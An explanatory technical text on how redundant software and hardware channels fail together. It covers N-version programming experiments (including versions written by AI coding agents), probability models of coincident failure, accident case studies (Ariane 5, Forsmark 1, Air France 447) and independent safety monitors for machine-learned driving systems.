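Knight and Leveson suggest that the programs shared faults because some parts of a problem are harder than others, and they don't blame the specification. The students' questionnaires support this, since their answers about which parts were most difficult were surprisingly similar. Another possibility is that compilers and tests catch one person's slips more easily than misconceptions that many people share. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

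### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics mainly objected that the experiment hadn't tested N-version programming as they understood it, because the students followed no prescribed method. Avizienis called it a "casual programming process". Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the definition in Avizienis's own papers, and that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed on 27% of the test inputs, although the experimenters may have chosen difficult inputs.

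The critics also considered the problem too small. Its specification was six pages long, while the one for a later UCLA experiment was 64. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer specification left programmers less room to differ because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. The UCLA researchers had concluded that they overspecified part of the logic, which supports this reply.

The UCLA researchers reported that their programs contained only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults cannot test independence, which depends on how often programs fail on the same input. The 11 faults found in the UCLA programs after acceptance included another identical pair, a higher proportion than before acceptance. These numbers are very small, but they fit the suggestion that testing removes individual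 slips and leaves shared misconceptions.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a stronger objection. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most of the programs make a similar error. If they fail in different ways, the voter detects the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no answer has failed too. This is right for flight controls, but a factory machine can simply stop. In the Swedish railway system, the signals turn red when the two programs disagree. However, a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so if two programs both wrongly indicate that there's no need to cut a motor's power, the voter detects no disagreement.

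Repeated experiments did more to settle the matter than argument. In a NASA experiment, four universities produced 20 programs from one specification. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reported the results, also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

### Why separate programmers produce dependent failures

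Dave Eckhardt, who later led the NASA experiment, had already worked out an explanation with Larry Lee in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagine the population of programs that programmers might write to a specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the fraction of these programs that fail on it, so θ is high for hard inputs and near zero for easy ones.

If two programs are chosen independently at random, each fails on a particular input x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². The failures are therefore independent when the input is fixed.

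In use, however, the input varies. Averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, one program fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is defined as E[θ²] − (E[θ])², which gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two failure probabilities. A variance is never negative, so on average two separately written programs fail together at least as often as this product predicts. The prediction is exact only if every input is equally difficult.

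Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each hard input defeats one program in ten, and that the rest defeat none. Then

- one program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³;
- multiplying gives 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ for both;
- the true probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴.

The pair fails a hundred times as often as multiplying the two failure probabilities suggests. Each program fails only on the hard inputs, so when one fails, the other has a one in ten chance of failing too. This 10% works like a beta factor, but it arises without any shared part or contact between the programmers.

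Even reliable programs don't fail independently if their failures are concentrated on the same few inputs. If every input instead defeated one program in 1,000, each program would be exactly as reliable as in the example, but the pair would fail only once in a million inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects majority voting. In one of their hypothetical cases, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. Bringing the failure probability below one in a billion then takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if they failed independently. Voting can also make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it with probability 3(0.6)² − 2(0.6)³, or about 65%, and adding more programs pushes this towards 100%. Eckhardt and Lee thought such cases unlikely.

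The formula describes averages over many possible pairs of programs. Two particular programs may have no failures in common, or one may fail on every input that the other fails on, as program 20 did with program 8. A developer also can't calculate θ for a new project, because that would take a large number of programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers can't assume any particular level of dependence and have to measure it.

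Testers who measure the failure rate of a pair of programs directly need about 4.6 million realistic demands without a failure to be 99% confident that the pair fails no more than once in a million demands.

### Using a different method for each version

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population. A developer can instead try to make the populations differ, for instance by giving each team a different programming language or a different way of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of an input under methods A and B, then

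P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard under A tend to be hard under B, and negative if they tend to be easy under B. In theory, two programs could therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard under method B, as under method A in the example above, and that each again defeats one program in ten. If the two methods have no hard inputs in common, a program written with A and one written with B never fail together. If their hard inputs are the same, the two programs fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, as before. To match the 10⁻⁶ that independence predicts, only one in 100 of A's hard inputs can also be hard under B, and a change of programming language is unlikely to reduce the overlap that much.

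In Knight and Leveson's data, the correlation was positive. Littlewood and colleagues report only one case of negative correlation, from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, and they call it "rather a contrived one". They see no way for a developer to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project.

Still, using two methods is usually sensible when either channel can act alone. If the methods are equally good, a mixed pair is on average no worse than a pair built with one method, and probably better. But a mixed pair can be worse if one method is weaker. Suppose that programs written with method B fail on half of the inputs that are hard under A. A mixed pair then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the probability for two programs written with A. In two-out-of-three voting, mixing methods can make the system less reliable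 even if all the methods are equally reliable.

Engineers often hope for more from functional diversity, in which the two channels measure different physical quantities. For example, a monitor could measure the motor's current while the controller measures its speed. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this makes the sensors less likely to break together, but not that it makes design faults in the two programs independent, because the same situations may be difficult for both teams.

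### What a second version still gains

Programs that fail dependently can still be much more reliable together than alone. Averaged over all 2,925 possible sets of three programs, Knight and Leveson's counts give a rate of about 37 inputs in a million on which at least two of the three fail, compared with 702 failures in a million for an average single program. This is a 19-fold improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, it would have been more than 600-fold. In the NASA experiment, the improvement was about 30-fold.

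Reliability varied widely around these averages. Some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, and a developer can't tell in advance whether the project will produce one of those sets.

Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which professional programmers took part. The system ran one program, tested its result and switched to a second program if the result failed the test. It masked about 70% of the failures that the first program would have caused on its own.

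Whether a second program is worth its cost depends on what else the money could buy. More testing brings smaller and smaller gains. In a study of large IBM systems, a third of the faults found were so rare that each would have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. But a second program also has less obvious drawbacks. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777's flight controls because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320 family. As of 2012, apparently no critical failure had occurred where Airbus used diversity, but nobody knows how the same aircraft would have done without it.

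Even identical copies of a program can protect against some software faults. Tandem sold computer systems in which two machines ran the same software slightly out of step. These systems tolerated 82% of the failures that software caused, because many faults cause a failure only when a machine is in an unusual internal state, and the other machine was in a different state. Running identical copies doesn't help when the input alone triggers the fault, as with the wrong speed limit in the factory.

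### Versions written by AI coding agents

Knight and Leveson's students spent an average of nearly 48 hours each on their programs. An AI coding agent, a language model that can write, run and correct programs by itself, can produce extra versions with little human work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with such agents, using the original specification. They used 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, in five agent systems, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

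The failures were again far from independent. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs; if failures were independent, about 115 such inputs would be expected (z = 29.20). The failures came from a few faults that recurred in different programs.

Changing the programming language made little difference to which inputs caused multiple programs to fail. Shape of Code counted the inputs that made at least two programs in the same language fail, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust, out of a total of 429. At least 416 inputs must therefore have done so in all three languages.

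At first sight, the AI programs look closer to independence than the students' programs. They had under four times as many joint failures as expected, while the students had ten times as many. But this statistic counts an input once, whether it defeats two programs or 40. Voting shows how much the difference matters:

| Programs | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, majority of three | Improvement |
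| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students (Knight and Leveson) | 702 | 37 | 19-fold |
| AI agents (Ron and colleagues) | 387 | 131 | 3-fold |

The average AI program failed less often than the average student program, but the average set of three AI programs failed more than three times as often as the average set of three student programs. In the students' experiment, each input that caused a joint failure caused an average of three of the 27 programs to fail. The voting result for the AI programs would be the same if each such input had caused about 18 of the 48 to fail. The difficult inputs apparently overlapped more among models from different companies than among students on opposite sides of the United States.

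Ron and colleagues are more positive. They call their results strong evidence that the technique is useful, since 11,844 of the 17,296 possible sets of three had no failures. A threefold gain may well be worth having when a new version costs so little. However, some of the sets without failures presumably contained two programs that never failed, and either program would have done just as well alone.

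There is also some doubt about what counts as a failure. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson held that ambiguity caused none of the shared faults they found. Ron and colleagues judged the results against their own reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests. If many agents read an unclear sentence one way and the reference program follows another reading, the comparison records a joint failure. Such a failure would still matter in a safety system, because the monitor would share the misreading with the controller, but a clearer specification could then remove much of the overlap.

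One program for one problem is also a narrow basis for conclusions about AI-written software. Ron and colleagues note that the models share much of their training data. Shape of Code adds that later studies with human programmers found lower error rates than the 1986 experiment did, so the comparison with students may make the AI programs look better than they should.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

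All these results concern two or more programs of similar complexity. A safety monitor can be far simpler than the controller it watches, and *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how a developer can take advantage of this. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that this software was free of faults. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler, so one might claim that its design has no faults.

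Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the pair never fails. The pair can therefore fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
2. To be on the safe side, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
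3. B is either perfect or not, whatever the current demand happens to be. If both probabilities are known, a failure of A on this demand therefore doesn't change the probability that B is imperfect.

It follows that

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, even though some demands are harder than others. A failure of A suggests that the demand is hard, and a hard demand makes an ordinary second program more likely to fail, but it can't add a fault to B.

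If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁵. That figure combines a 99% chance that the pair will never fail through a design fault with a 1% chance that it may fail as often as A does alone. If 1,000 factories install the same monitor, its design is perfect in all of them or in none.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel can make the system safe by itself, and very little equipment connects the two.
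- "Perfect" means that B never violates the real safety requirement. It isn't enough for B to follow its written specification.
- The calculation leaves out random hardware failures, which the developer has to add.
- The two probabilities are known.

In practice, an assessor can only estimate the two probabilities, and the estimates may be linked. If A fails during testing, for example, the assessor may begin to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so have less faith in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some fault is common to both channels. They assume that such a fault makes the pair fail on every demand, so the bound becomes approximately

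C + p_A × p_B

With the figures above and a C of 10⁻⁵, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better channels would help only a little. If p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby chose 10⁻⁵ for C partly because British assessors of nuclear systems don't accept claims of a lower probability for common-cause faults.

*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) also addresses linked estimates. One result by the same two researchers, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts", doesn't require the estimates to be independent. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴. The chance that at least one of these claims is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so the assessor can be at least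 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. The remaining doubt of up to 15% is large for a safety system.

The weakest point of the method is p_B, because nobody has much experience of estimating it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for software that developers have analysed very thoroughly, for instance with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Such analysis has a lot to achieve, since 21 of the 27 student programs in the 1986 experiment were imperfect even though they were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. Littlewood and Rushby also say that if the final checks find a fault in B, the claim of perfection is lost and the developer has to replace the whole channel rather than repair it.

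A monitor with the power to stop a machine can do so when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby count these false alarms as a separate kind of failure with its own consequences, which is another reason to keep the monitor simple.

A proof of correctness can't reveal an error in the specification. If the factory motor's specification contains the wrong speed limit, a developer can prove that the monitor enforces that limit, but the monitor will still be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby observe that critical aircraft software generally meets its detailed requirements, and that the faults are often in the requirements. They therefore recommend that a monitor check the claims in the safety case for the whole system. The factory motor's monitor would then enforce a limit derived from the danger to the operator.

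## Accidents in which redundant channels failed together

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds into its launch sequence because both of its guidance units, which were running the same program, had shut down about a twentieth of a second apart. The software experiments counted how often programs fail on the same input, whereas accident investigators start from one occasion on which redundant channels failed together and trace how it happened, often to a fraction of a second.

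### Ariane 501: one program in both units

An inertial reference unit measures a rocket's movements and orientation. Ariane 5 carried two, with identical hardware and software, according to the official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996). One supplied the main computer with data while the other ran on standby. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the standby unit.

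The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine that aligned the unit before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, when its results had no use. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

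The routine converted a number that depended on horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed well below this limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. Counting from the command to ignite the main engine, the sequence was:

- **36.7 seconds:** The number exceeds the limit in the standby unit, which shuts down.
- **About 0.05 seconds later:** The active unit shuts down for the same reason. It sends the main computer diagnostic data, which the computer treats as flight data.
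- **The next two seconds:** The computer swivels the engine nozzles as far as they will go, to correct a deviation that hasn't occurred.
- **39 seconds:** The rocket, now at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, breaks up and destroys itself.

ISO 26262 groups the initiators of dependent failures by type. Two copies of one program fall under components of identical type, and their shared specification is a systematic coupling. The rocket's two units ran slightly out of step, as Tandem's paired computers did, but this couldn't keep them from failing together because the rocket's own movement triggered the fault.

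The shutdowns followed the specification, which required a unit to stop its processor after any software exception (an error that interrupts the program). This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because a healthy unit can take over from the faulty one, but in this case the rule shut down two healthy units. The board traced the rule to the Ariane programme's culture of considering only random hardware failures.

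Engineers could have found this dependence with the methods available at the time. They had searched the code for risky operations and identified seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected only four to keep the processor's workload below 80%, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

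Testing offered two more chances to find the problem. The supplier could have fed simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight into a real unit on the ground, and the board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. The project also ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software models in place of the inertial units. It had planned to use the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it regarded them as already qualified.

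A second program written by another team might not have helped, because it would have followed the same specification, which omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory and included the shutdown rule. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, treats the accident as a case study in system engineering, which seems the right place to look for the cause.

The board made 14 recommendations. The first was to switch off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off. Others were to put trajectory data into specifications and tests, to run complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible, and to keep sensors sending their best estimates after an error. The board also wanted the programme to consider software faults when deciding which components were critical. It did not explicitly recommend a second unit of a different design.

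### Forsmark 1: one surge and four protected supplies

Forsmark 1 is a boiling water reactor in Sweden. Its safety equipment draws power from four parallel electrical systems, A to D, any two of which are enough. Each has a diesel generator and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which uses batteries to keep essential equipment running without a break. KSU (2007), a training company owned by Sweden's reactor operators, based its account on reports by the plant's operator and the nuclear regulator, SKI.

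On 25 July 2006, workers in a switchyard outside the plant caused a short circuit on the 400-kilovolt grid. They had misjudged how to set up the switchyard's protection, so it didn't isolate the fault within the usual tenth of a second. The plant's generators disconnected from the grid, and a brief but large overvoltage spread through the plant's internal network.

| Time after the short circuit | Event |
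| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds (13:20:20) | The generators disconnect from the grid |
| 2 seconds | The UPS units in systems A and B shut down |
| 24 seconds | Diesel generator C connects to its system, but A does not |
| 35 seconds | With two measuring channels tripped, the reactor shuts down completely |
| 37 seconds | Diesel generator D connects, but B does not |
| 22 minutes | Operators restore power to A and B by hand |
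| 45 minutes | The shift manager confirms that the reactor is safely shut down and stable |

All four diesel generators had started, but two couldn't connect because they needed power from the UPS units that had just failed. The diesel backup therefore depended on the battery backup, though a diagram showing both in each system would suggest two separate layers.

The surge was therefore a common cause of the two UPS failures, each of which then cascaded to a diesel generator. The surge reached both UPS units through a shared internal network, and the units were similar components with a similar weakness. The loss of power also disabled some control room screens and the position indicators for half the control rods, so the operators had to infer from neutron measurements that the rods were in the core.

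Systems C and D kept the reactor cool. The water stayed at least 1.9 metres above the top of the core, and the fuel was not damaged. KSU says the other two UPS units probably survived because of small differences between the electrical circuits, though nobody had designed those differences as protection.

The operator and SKI judged that if all four systems had failed, staff could still have connected them to the normal supply in time. If the reserve grid had also been dead and no diesel generator had connected, staff would have had 40 to 60 minutes to find power, and some fuel damage might have followed. A core meltdown would have been very probable only after eight hours without any successful action.

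The designers' safety analysis had not assumed that a grid fault could produce such high voltages inside the plant. The trade publication Evertiq reported that AEG, which made the UPS units, concluded that they had worked within their specified limits. KTH's *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), an expert's letter to the operator, objected that AEG had not fully explained why two of the four units failed, and that a UPS could reasonably be expected to handle such a fault. Both AEG and the expert can be right if the specification did not cover surges of this size.

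The size of the surge was perhaps hard to foresee, since it depended on an error in someone else's switchyard. The link between the UPS units and the diesel generators is harder to excuse, because an engineer who had traced everything a generator needs to connect should have found it. There had also been a warning of sorts. Spiegel Online's *Nuclear Scare* (2006) describes a similar incident at Germany's Philippsburg plant in 1992, which began with a defective electrical component.

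Testing had missed another fault. In 2005, the plant had replaced the devices that disconnect its turbine generators when their frequency drops too low. Unlike the old devices, the new ones worked only if the three phases of the supply were connected in the right order. Nobody noticed that the order was wrong, so the protection failed on both generators. If it had worked, the diesel-backed systems would have received power automatically.

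Before allowing a restart, SKI required the operator to make the battery-backed network withstand larger surges, and to secure the control room displays and the power supply from the diesel generators. Nord Pool (2006), the Nordic power exchange, reported that SKI also required that staff be able to control the plant's gas turbine from the control room. Investigators found partly similar equipment elsewhere, and four Swedish reactors stood idle for about two months, one of them for more than six months.

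The event report on Forsmark-1, republished by the Laka Foundation, rates the incident at level 1 on the seven-level international scale for its effect on the reactor, then raises it to level 2 because of the common-cause failure. The Swiss regulator HSK (2007) advised operators to train crews more often for the loss of redundant systems and of control room displays. The Nuclear Energy Agency set up a task group in 2008 because other plants might have the same weaknesses, according to its *Status of Country Regulatory Response to the Forsmark-1 Event 25 July 2006* (2011).

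### Air France 447: three probes in the same ice

An airliner's Pitot probes are small tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, from which computers calculate the airspeed. French accident investigator BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes three independent speed-measuring systems on the Airbus A330, each with its own probe and computer. A separate controller heats each probe.

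The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one differs too much from the others, they reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both and switch to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

None of this separation kept the probes out of the same cloud. At high altitude, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them, and the blockage usually lasts a minute or two. This probably happened to flight 447 over the Atlantic, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris:

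| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:10:04 | Two of the three measured speeds fall at almost the same moment |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the flight controls lose some protections |
| 2:10:07 | The third speed falls |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, for 54 seconds |
| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds are valid and consistent again |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

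The probes were not resistant enough to ice, and because they were similar, all three were affected. The ice caused only about a minute of false readings. The computers detected the disagreement between the readings almost at once and handed control to the pilots, one of whom pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew never recognised the stall. BEA's simulation suggests that without the pilot's inputs the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude.

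The last protection was therefore the crew, who had to recognise the problem and follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or closely related A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. It found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure, although all the aircraft stayed within safe limits.

The stall warning also depended on the probes. It sounds when the angle between the wing and the airflow exceeds a threshold that depends on the measured speed. In the first 15 seconds, the false speeds probably raised the threshold and silenced the warning when it should have sounded. Later, with the probes clear, the aircraft was stalled so deeply that the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Below that speed the computers treat the angle as invalid, so the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.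 ISO would list this dependence under shared information inputs.

Comparing the probes can also fail to detect a fault, because two blocked probes can agree. In two of the 13 earlier cases, the autopilot came back on while two speed readings matched but were both wrong.

Safety analysis had identified the shared cause years before this accident. In 2001, the French authorities ordered airlines to replace an earlier model of probe after faults probably caused by ice crystals or water. In December 2008, Airbus presented 17 cases of temporary blockage since 2003, nine of them in 2008. Airbus and the European regulator, EASA, kept the failure in the second-lowest of four severity classes because they assumed a trained crew would cope. In March 2009, EASA decided not to make a newer probe compulsory. Air France began fitting it voluntarily, and the first of its aircraft received the new probes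 on 30 May, two days before the accident.

The certification tests were also a poor guide to whether the pitot probes would block in flight. The rules covered supercooled water droplets up to 30,000 feet, but flight 447 was at 35,000 feet among ice crystals. Airbus's tests were stricter and included crystals, with an assumed diameter of 1 millimetre, but no wind tunnel could reproduce all the conditions an aircraft might meet. The regulator already knew of blockages in service, which were better evidence than the tests.

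After the accident, EASA banned the older Thales probe from these aircraft and allowed the newer Thales model in only one of the three positions. The rule still allowed three identical probes from the competing manufacturer, Goodrich, and Air France had chosen that arrangement by February 2010. This may have been sensible, since mixing designs can make a system less reliable when one design is weaker, but a weakness in the Goodrich probe could again affect all three. EASA also told crews to wait until the speeds had been consistent with flight for 30 seconds before reconnecting the autopilot, and in 2011 it proposed certification rules that include ice crystals.

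### Using accident reports as evidence

A list of initiators might have prompted an engineer to note that the channels in these systems shared software, a network or the same weather. The investigations also showed how the shared feature led to the loss of protection. Few people would have thought to ask whether a stall warning could stop because the stall was too deep. Once investigators have described such a mechanism, other engineers can look for it in their own designs, for example by checking whether a second backup needs power from the first.

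Accident reports can't supply a beta factor, because investigators write them when the channels have failed together. A flight on which one unit fails and the other takes over seldom leads to a public inquiry. If ten accidents involve identical channels and one involves diverse channels, identical channels may still be safer, provided more than ten times as many comparable systems use them.

Even the unusually good record for Pitot probes doesn't give a failure rate, because calculating one from Airbus's 17 cases would require knowing how many flights had passed through similar ice without trouble. The number of cases is also uncertain, because airlines reported more blockages to EASA after the loss of flight 447, including some that had happened before the accident.

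Hindsight also makes a missed dependence look easier to find than it was. The Ariane board acknowledged that reviewers in a programme of that size deal successfully with thousands of potential failures, and that design errors of this type are hard to detect. The engineers had to choose which of many assumptions to test without knowing, as investigators later did, which one was false. This excuses the unprotected variable on Ariane more than it excuses the airspeed probes, because airlines had been reporting the probes' shared failure for years.

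## Independent monitors for machine-learned functions

The Ariane engineers could have found the overflow that destroyed the rocket by reading their program. Engineers cannot check a self-driving car's neural network this way, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of values set by training rather than on written instructions. When such a network could hurt people, developers therefore often add a second, simpler component that they can verify.

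### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this idea for control systems under the name Simplex. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simple, verifiable backup, and switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region. Engineers also call the two parts the doer and the checker. Some checkers can only block a command, while others can take over control.

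The hard part is deciding when to switch. If the monitor waits until a crash is imminent, the backup can no longer prevent it. At each step, the monitor has to check whether the backup could still bring the car to safety one step later. Suppose the backup brakes at 6 m/s² and up to a second passes before the brakes act. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs

v + v²/12 metres

to stop. This is about 34 metres at 54 km/h, and 105 metres at twice that speed. The network may drive as it likes while the nearest obstacle ahead is farther away than this.

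The monitor must also be able to detect an obstacle at that distance. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, whose monitor uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A conventional algorithm groups neighbouring laser points into objects. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With made-up values of 0.01 for k and 0.1 metres for b, the guarantee for an obstacle half a metre high ends at 40 metres, so the car must not exceed about 60 km/h. For an obstacle 30 centimetres high, the limit falls to about 38 km/h.

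The safety proof is short. The monitor passes the network's action to the car only if a check confirms that it is safe, and otherwise substitutes the backup's action, which is safe by assumption. Every action that reaches the car is therefore safe. Most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions:

- The check never approves an unsafe action.
- The car starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, and the backup's action always leads to another such state.
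- The monitor operates within the conditions for which its designers verified it.
- The sensors and brakes work.
- Obstacles stand still or move away from the car.

The last assumption does not hold when a child runs into the road. Bansal and colleagues point out that it still holds on motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic.

None of these assumptions concerns the quality of the network, so the developer can retrain or replace it without redoing the proof. Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a possibly perfect monitor has a similar advantage. But when the assumptions don't hold, the car's safety depends on how often the monitor fails when the network does.

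### Scenes that mislead both

If the monitor uses the same front camera as the network, low sun can wash out the image so badly that neither detects a pedestrian. This can happen even when the camera performs as specified in its data sheet and both programs run as their developers intended, so an engineer would find no broken part or programming error.

ISO 26262 is about malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), including performance limits in equipment that is working as designed. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* proposes ways to extend dependent failure analysis to such limits. Engineers then have to look for scenes as well as faults:

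| Shared | Scene | What happens | Possible measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | Low sun ahead | Both miss a pedestrian | Give the monitor LiDAR or radar |
| Map | Road works have moved the lanes | Both follow the old lane | Compare the map with sensor data |
| Training data | A horse-drawn carriage | Two networks fail to recognise it | Brake for any large object, whatever it is |
| Labelling rules | Someone pushing a bicycle, labelled as a cyclist | Both predict the wrong speed | Label the monitor's data by different rules |
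| Weather | Thick fog | Camera and LiDAR both lose range | Lower the speed limit in fog |

The fog shows why a second type of sensor may not be enough. It resembles the ice that blocked all three of flight 447's airspeed probes, except that every sensor can stay within its specification in fog.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) presents a design with several defences against such scenes. Several different AI models interpret the sensor data, and a voter discards any output that deviates too far from the others. A separate path without AI groups LiDAR points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. An "anomaly monitor" looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to the path without AI. Aslam and colleagues have tested the monitors in real vehicles.

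Aslam and colleagues describe the two paths as independent, but both can draw on the same LiDAR. The voter can also miss an error that the AI models share. In one of their examples, a perception system may mistake a picture of a car on a billboard for a real car. If all the models make this mistake, the voter has nothing to discard. The fallback path helps only if the anomaly monitor flags the scene as unusual, so a missed anomaly leaves the AI models in control.

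Measuring shared performance limits also takes a lot of data. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the developer wants to be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the pedestrians the network misses. As with fault injection, the test needs about 3,000 cases without a joint failure, so here the monitor must catch all of about 3,000 pedestrians that the network misses. Finding that many takes about 30 million pedestrians. A simulator can generate them easily, but only in scenes that somebody has thought to model.

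### How further training can weaken a monitor

Developers could save a great deal of testing by assessing the network and the monitor separately. They would measure the monitor's coverage, which is the fraction of would-be crashes that it prevents. If the network alone crashes at a rate r, the monitored car crashes at a rate of

r × (1 − coverage)

After each round of training, the developer would only have to measure r again.

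Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, used a simulated town to show that this shortcut can fail. They trained a network to drive and saved five versions of it during training. Each version attempted 2,400 trips, which ended when the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed every trip with a monitor that used no machine learning and relied on LiDAR, a sensor the network did not have. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but never cause one.

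These are the results with twice the normal number of other vehicles:

| Version of the network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |

Version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The crash rate with the monitor also rose from version 2 to version 5 at the other three traffic levels, by 4% to 14%. A developer who put version 5's crash rate and version 2's coverage into the formula would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all four levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

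For example, suppose a network causes 100 dangerous situations and the monitor resolves 75 of them, leaving 25 crashes. Further training eliminates 50 of the situations the monitor would have resolved. It also teaches the network to drive faster, which creates five new situations that the monitor can't resolve. The network now causes 55 dangerous situations instead of 100, but 30 of them end in a crash, up from 25.

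The monitor in the experiment had its own sensor and a different kind of software, and it did not change. Yet in the traffic shown in the table, the probability that it failed when the network failed rose from 25% to 40%. Training seems to have removed many of the network's errors that the monitor could correct. Knight and Leveson's dispute with their critics raised a similar possibility, that testing might remove individual slips but leave the mistakes that programs share.

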